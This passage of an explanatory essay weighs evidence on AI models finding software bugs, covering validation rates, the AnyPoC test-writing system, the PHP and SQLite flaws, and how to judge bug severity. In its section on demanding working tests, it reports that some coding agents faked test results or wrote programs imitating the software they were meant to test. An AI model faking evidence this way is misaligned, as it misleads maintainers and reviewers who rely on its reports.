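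Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. So we can work out from the 94.2% true-positive rate how many of the reviewed reports are false, but not how many were already known or unwanted. Duplicates are evidently common. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell in November because many of the findings Anthropic had reported duplicated its other findings.

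Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, doubts the rate itself. In September, he counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger and 247 that were withdrawn or duplicates (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). These counts are weaker evidence against the rate than they look, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and files them again, and a real bug can wait months for a fix. They are better evidence of how few findings had reached the end of the process.

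Schneier complained in a follow-up blog post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them, or 12%.

### Demanding a test that works

A report is much easier to check if it comes with a program or an input that triggers the bug, but a model can fake this evidence. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that made up test results, or wrote a small program that imitated the software instead of using it.

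AnyPoC divides the work between agents. One compares each bug report with the code and documentation. According to one report, Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, broke Rust's rules by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. The agent found that the rule had changed between two versions of Rust's documentation and rejected the report. If a report passes this check, another agent writes a test and runs it. A separate checker then reruns the test in a fresh environment, without access to the second agent's reasoning, and judges whether a real user could run into the problem.

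Zhao and colleagues compared AnyPoC with ordinary coding agents on 96 real bug reports and 96 false ones:

| System | Real bugs with a valid test | Real bugs rejected | False reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 2 | 4 |
| AnyPoC with the same Claude model | 62 | 28 | 82 |
| Codex | 47 | 9 | 14 |
| AnyPoC with the same GPT model | 61 | 33 | 92 |

The ordinary agents almost never reported failure, so their verdicts were nearly useless for filtering out false reports. AnyPoC rejected most of the false reports, but also about a third of the real bugs. It had an advantage because it had already rejected half of the false reports before, though it did about as well on the other half, which people had filed. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer ones probably need less supervision. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, from the database company Materialize, reports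 that in limited trials Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 but raised fewer false alarms, because it did more to check that a bug could really occur.

A test of this kind can expose a bug that doesn't cause a crash. AnyPoC found that when Firefox's JavaScript engine negated the text "2147483648", one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer, the optimized code always fell back to a slower routine. The answer was still correct, but the test timed the operation at 165 milliseconds, compared with 5 for a smaller number.

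Zhao and colleagues also published a nearly unfiltered count. A simple agent that looked for bugs similar to past ones wrote about 2,700 reports on 12 large systems, including Firefox, SQLite and OpenSSL. AnyPoC and three of the researchers narrowed these to 121 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 108 and fixed 92. That is about one new bug for every 22 reports, so the 121 alone would make the agent look much more reliable than it was. Most of the other reports were duplicates or not bugs, although AnyPoC presumably discarded some real ones.

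### Holding reports back

Even with a working test, someone who knows the software has to judge whether the behaviour is wrong. Nicholas Carlini, who filed the five-line Rust program, says he isn't a Rust expert. According to Faisal, Carlini is holding back a batch of other candidates until someone has checked them, to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

Checking reports is slow. Before Anthropic reported any of the Python bugs, three people reviewed each one and dropped it if any of them was unsure. Each review took about an hour. At that rate, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to check GPT-5.6 Sol's 8,285 reports on PROBE, or about 15 hours for each report that matched a bug the maintainers fixed in the following 18 months.

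Waiting to report a bug also has drawbacks. Users keep running the faulty software, and someone else may find the bug in the meantime, which can make the report redundant. Garrity counted 18 findings in the ledger that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE, another company, found and provided a fix for well before Anthropic's report arrived.

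### What reaches maintainers

Mythos produced five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Garrity reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, judged three to be false alarms, one a bug but not a vulnerability, and one a vulnerability. If each finding had a 94% chance of being real, the chance of at least three false alarms in five would be less than 1 in 500. Garrity chose the example because it supports his doubts, so we shouldn't read too much into that number. Stenberg may also apply a stricter standard than the security firms do.

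Precision is likely to be lower on a program like curl, because years of review have left fewer real bugs to find. Suppose a model raises four false alarms on every program. Its precision is 91% on a program where it also finds 40 real bugs, but 33% on one where it finds only two. A precision rate measured across hundreds of projects will therefore tend to be too high for the most heavily reviewed ones.

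Firefox's developers have had a better experience. They confirmed all 32 bugs that AnyPoC found in their browser and told the researchers they had "noticed many great findings". According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla also found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla has paid staff and was running the model on its own code, which most open-source maintainers can't do.

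There is less evidence for Linux. The kernel's developers have acted on reports from Claude and BMC-Agent, but nobody has published a count of the reports they rejected.

Even correct reports can overwhelm maintainers. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down because they couldn't design patches fast enough. They were also dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Other maintainers have asked for Anthropic's findings without waiting for outside review. Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without that review, so the 94.2% rate may not apply to most of them.

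Large companies have the same difficulty with their own closed software. In a recorded meeting in May, a Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up with the bugs Mythos was finding, according to a ProPublica investigation republished on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page.

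## How should the importance of a reported bug be judged?

Maintainers who receive more correct reports than they can handle have to decide which bugs to fix first. Readers of an announcement face a similar problem with less information. They usually learn the number of bugs, their severity and age, whether they have CVE numbers, and how famous the software is.

### Counts, labels and catalogue numbers

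Counting bugs gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one, and the total depends on what the counter considers a single bug. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, fixed two related flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that OpenAI and a security firm called Calif independently reported the same root cause on August 11. OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, later reported further ways to attack it. We could count this as two vulnerabilities or four reports.

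A CVE number only identifies a vulnerability, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Each PHP flaw has one, and so does the eBPF bug that Red Hat rated Moderate because only an administrator could exploit it. Still, a CVE number usually means that someone has looked at the report. Between July and October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. NumPy's negative Wald samples wouldn't normally get a CVE number, even if they spoiled many calculations, because CVEs leave out bugs that no attacker can exploit.

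Severity labels are more informative. The most common scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more counts as critical. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that both PHP flaws scored 9.2. Rumours had put the score at 10. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the rumours were right about how bad the problem was but wrong about most of the details.

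But a severity label depends on who assigns it. Claude rated the libexpat bug high, while the library's maintainer rated it medium. The same label can also cover very different bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 flaws, all labelled "high-severity", but Axios reports that they ranged from ones that could crash a system to ones that could corrupt memory. A crash in a document viewer is usually a nuisance, while memory corruption may let an attacker run their own code.

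Labels can also be too low, because they describe each bug by itself. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes a slide from an internal Microsoft meeting. The slide showed that Claude Mythos Preview had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April 2026 alone. Microsoft was fixing those two groups first and planned to get to the "moderate" ones eventually. Vinh Nguyen, who advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker can chain four low-level flaws into the equivalent of a severe one. Microsoft replied that it has long taken chaining into account.

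SharePoint is closed software, so outsiders can't check these bugs as they could check the five-line Rust program. But Microsoft has little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own product at a private meeting, so its labels are more credible than they would be in an announcement by the company that sells the model.

### Four steps from a bug to harm

We can learn more by asking what has to happen before a bug lets an attacker hurt anyone:

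1. The faulty code has to be reachable in normal use.
2. An attacker has to be able to control what it does, for example by choosing the input.
3. The attack has to work despite other defences, such as a login or the operating system's protections for memory.
4. Many installations have to contain the bug and use settings that expose it.

The PHP flaws clearly meet the first three conditions. They are in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP website uses. On an Apache web server running the mod_php module, someone without an account could trigger the first flaw before any of the website's own code ran. The PHP Foundation says researchers demonstrated a complete takeover with default settings.

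The number of installations at risk is harder to estimate. Nearly 70% of websites use PHP, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, but many of them don't use Apache with mod_php. The confirmed attack on PHP-FPM, another common setup, went through the code of particular applications. Daubois adds that for some other setups, the researchers' only evidence of vulnerability was an analysis of the source code.

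Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, but the count doesn't show how many were vulnerable. At least 758,000 of them (15%) disclosed a version too old to receive patches, and the true share is probably higher because servers don't have to disclose their version. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched.

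Hundreds of websites went offline on October 21, including some of Wikipedia's services, and the internet company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks. Some of this disruption happened because details of the bug began to leak the day before the patch was ready. Even so, no other bug in this area has had consequences on that scale.

The second and third steps don't apply to a bug that does damage without an attacker. The importance of such a bug depends on how often it happens and how bad the result is.

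### Sixteen years in SQLite

The data race in SQLite, which its developers call the WAL-reset bug, is of this kind. In its optional write-ahead log (WAL) mode, SQLite first writes changes to a separate log file. It periodically copies them into the main database, a step called a checkpoint. Once it has copied everything, it can start the log again from the beginning. The bug occurs if one connection restarts the log just as another is starting a checkpoint. The checkpoint can then mark new changes as copied when they haven't been, so they never reach the database, leaving it corrupt.

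The bug was in SQLite from 2010 until March 2026, but its age doesn't show that it was extremely hard to find. A bug can go unreported for years because it almost never causes trouble. The SQLite developers estimate from usage data that this one corrupts databases no more often than failing drives or cosmic rays do, so anyone who did lose data probably blamed the hardware.

Old programs will also contain old bugs even if none of them is especially well hidden. Suppose each bug has a 10% chance of being found in any year. A program that started with 100 bugs would still have 18 or 19 of them after 16 years. An announcement that mentions the age of the oldest one will sound impressive, although that bug was no harder to find than the others.

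People found the WAL-reset bug because it kept breaking one company's service. Tailscale's *How we tracked down a 16-year-old SQLite bug* (2026) describes 19 cases of database corruption over six months, starting in August 2025. Tailscale, which runs private networks for its customers, controls SQLite's checkpoints itself and runs them very often, so it was much more likely than most users to hit the bug. Its engineers reviewed their own code and found nothing, then paid SQLite's developers to help.

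The first good clue came from a log of every change to the database, which showed that a completed write had vanished. SQLite's developers built a tool to trace what happened during checkpoints, and Tailscale ran it on its live servers. After the next corruption, the developers used the trace to find the data race. Tailscale's account doesn't mention a language model or a proof. SQLite's developers never reproduced the bug in ordinary use, but a customer had been running into it for months.

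Others reproduced the bug quickly once a description of it was published. In *Hunting a 16-year-old SQLite bug with TLA+*, Manino and Carretero wrote a small formal model of how SQLite writes to the log and makes checkpoints. A model checker then found a sequence of only 20 states that violated their invariant that no page of data goes missing. Separately, Antithesis had Claude prepare the old version of SQLite for its testing tool, which triggered the bug in 15 minutes. The fixed version passed the same test.

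The difficulty in finding this bug was knowing where to look and how much detail to keep. The people in both exercises knew which part of SQLite to examine, which was a big advantage. The formal model also had to include that a checkpoint works from an earlier copy of some of the log's details. Someone who modelled a checkpoint as a single instantaneous step would have missed the bug, even with the right invariant.

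Manino and Carretero call the SQLite bug's real-world impact very low. SQLite's developers urge people to upgrade but say it isn't an emergency. Most programs that use SQLite never meet the conditions for the bug, but it caused months of outages at Tailscale. Neither a severity label nor SQLite's fame shows how much the impact differs between users.

### Did proof find the most important bugs?

None of the three best-known recent claims seems to have involved a proof attempt. Calif found the first PHP flaw during an audit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin reports that Calif used only generally available models and no special tooling, and that the firm thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. The audit was part of a programme that, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), combines research by models with review by human experts.

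People hadn't entirely missed this flaw, though Sabin writes that its discovery proves AI can find critical flaws that people had missed for decades. A PHP developer found the first signs of it in 2024, while fixing a problem from an earlier audit. The security team suspected that it might be exploitable but couldn't find a concrete way to exploit it. Every possible fix had serious drawbacks, and the team couldn't agree on one. The reports in August 2026 settled the matter by demonstrating how much damage the flaw could do.

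There is no sign that Microsoft asked Mythos Preview for proofs when it searched SharePoint. Axios reports that in the search that found the 500 flaws, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 standard tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no specific instructions. For one of those flaws, in a library for GIF images, Claude wrote a "proof of concept", which demonstrates that a bug is real, much like a counterexample, and does not prove code correct. Claude's work on the Ghostscript flaw came closest to proof-oriented reasoning, because it inferred a rule from an old fix and looked for a place that broke it.

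The validation of the 500 flaws was fairly good, since an Anthropic employee or an outside researcher confirmed each one. But confirmation shows only that a flaw exists. Someone would still need to go through the four steps for each flaw to judge how much it matters.

These cases raise the standard for proof-oriented methods. If experts can find a flaw as serious as PHP's with an ordinary model, a new method has to find important bugs that this approach would miss, or find equally important ones more cheaply.

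### Finding flaws and exploiting them

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. Announcements often conflate the two skills, but an attacker needs both. An exploit can come long after the first signs of a weakness. The first signs of the PHP flaw came to light in 2024, but nobody demonstrated an attack until 2026.

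Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploitation when it combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test that skill, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker, because there was no suitable public benchmark on which the best models still had room to improve. Epoch AI instead counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 organizations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The new model's ability may not explain the whole increase, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using it. These organizations would probably have found many more vulnerabilities with an older model too if they had spent as much on searching.

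curl was a harder test, because its maintainers had reportedly used several other AI scanners before Mythos Preview. The only vulnerability that the new model found there was a low-severity one. Epoch AI suggests that the earlier tools had already found everything that Mythos Preview could have. This is plausible for curl, but it's a lot to infer about other software from one unusually well-checked program.

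Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that the number of additional flaws it would find on a fixed budget was uncertain. Its main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

Anthropic's later benchmark of 21 logic bugs partly fills this gap because each model had the same code and the same number of runs. Newer models did better on the benchmark, although some of the improvement may come from memory.

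The PHP discovery supports Epoch AI's caution. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in 2026, but researchers using other models made the danger clear in August. The finding was very important and didn't require Mythos, but Mythos wasn't necessarily worse, since its scan may have flagged the problem. Epoch AI's verdict on exploits still stands, while the doubt about finding flaws is somewhat smaller for newer models.

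### What a fair comparison needs

The curl result also shows how much the order of the searches matters. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and two methods would each find 60% of them, independently of each other. The first one to run finds 60. After the maintainers fix those, the second finds 24 of the remaining 40 and looks less than half as good. Running first can also be a disadvantage. Fuzzers that have run on a project for years get no credit for the bugs they found long ago, while a new method gets credit for the remaining bugs it finds. To compare methods fairly, we need to start them all on the same version of the code.

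They also need the same budget, including the cost of failed runs and of checking the reports. Code-Augur, for example, found more new bugs than Claude Code, but each of its audits cost nearly three times as much. For older tools, the budget should include enough engineering time to write good test programs, because a fuzzer without a suitable oracle will miss nearly every logic bug.

Human help is the hardest thing to equalize. Antithesis contrasts its 15 minutes with the months Tailscale spent on the WAL-reset bug. But Tailscale didn't know that SQLite was at fault. Antithesis already knew which version had the bug, and had Claude write a test that exercised the log and its checkpoints. The result is useful because it shows that the tool can reproduce a known race. For a fair comparison with Tailscale's search, Antithesis would have needed to start with a corrupt database and no explanation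 for it.

A good trial of proof-oriented methods might have three teams look for bugs in the current versions of ten mature programs. One team would ask a model for informal correctness proofs, another would use the same model for plain code review, and the third would use fuzzers and other older tools. The teams would be equally experienced and have the same budget and working hours. Maintainers would then judge all the reports without knowing which method had produced them, and record how serious each bug was. Anthropic's benchmark comes closest to this, but it used known bugs and did not account for severity or false alarms.

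### Four discoveries compared

The PHP flaws are by far the most important, although proof had no obvious role in finding them. The Rust bug is better evidence for proof-oriented reasoning but has hardly any practical effect. The jq and NumPy bugs fall somewhere in between.

| Question | Rust bug | PHP flaws | jq advisories | NumPy fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did it come to light? | Informal proof attempt | Expert audits using models, after first signs in 2024 | Model-written contracts and a model checker | Model-written property-based test |
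| Is it reachable in normal use? | Hardly ever | Yes, in code that nearly every request uses | Unclear from the test programs alone | Yes, with some settings |
| Can an attacker control it? | Only by adding code to a program | Yes, without an account | Maintainers treated both as security issues | No obvious way |
| Does an attack work despite other defences? | No known attack | Yes, on one default setup | Unclear | Not relevant |
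| How many installations does it affect? | Compilers since 2019, but very few programs | At most about 70% of websites, probably far fewer | Older versions of jq | Programs that draw Wald samples with those settings |
| Is there a fix? | Not by December 3, 2026 | Yes, but not for the oldest versions | Yes, in version 1.8.2 | Yes |
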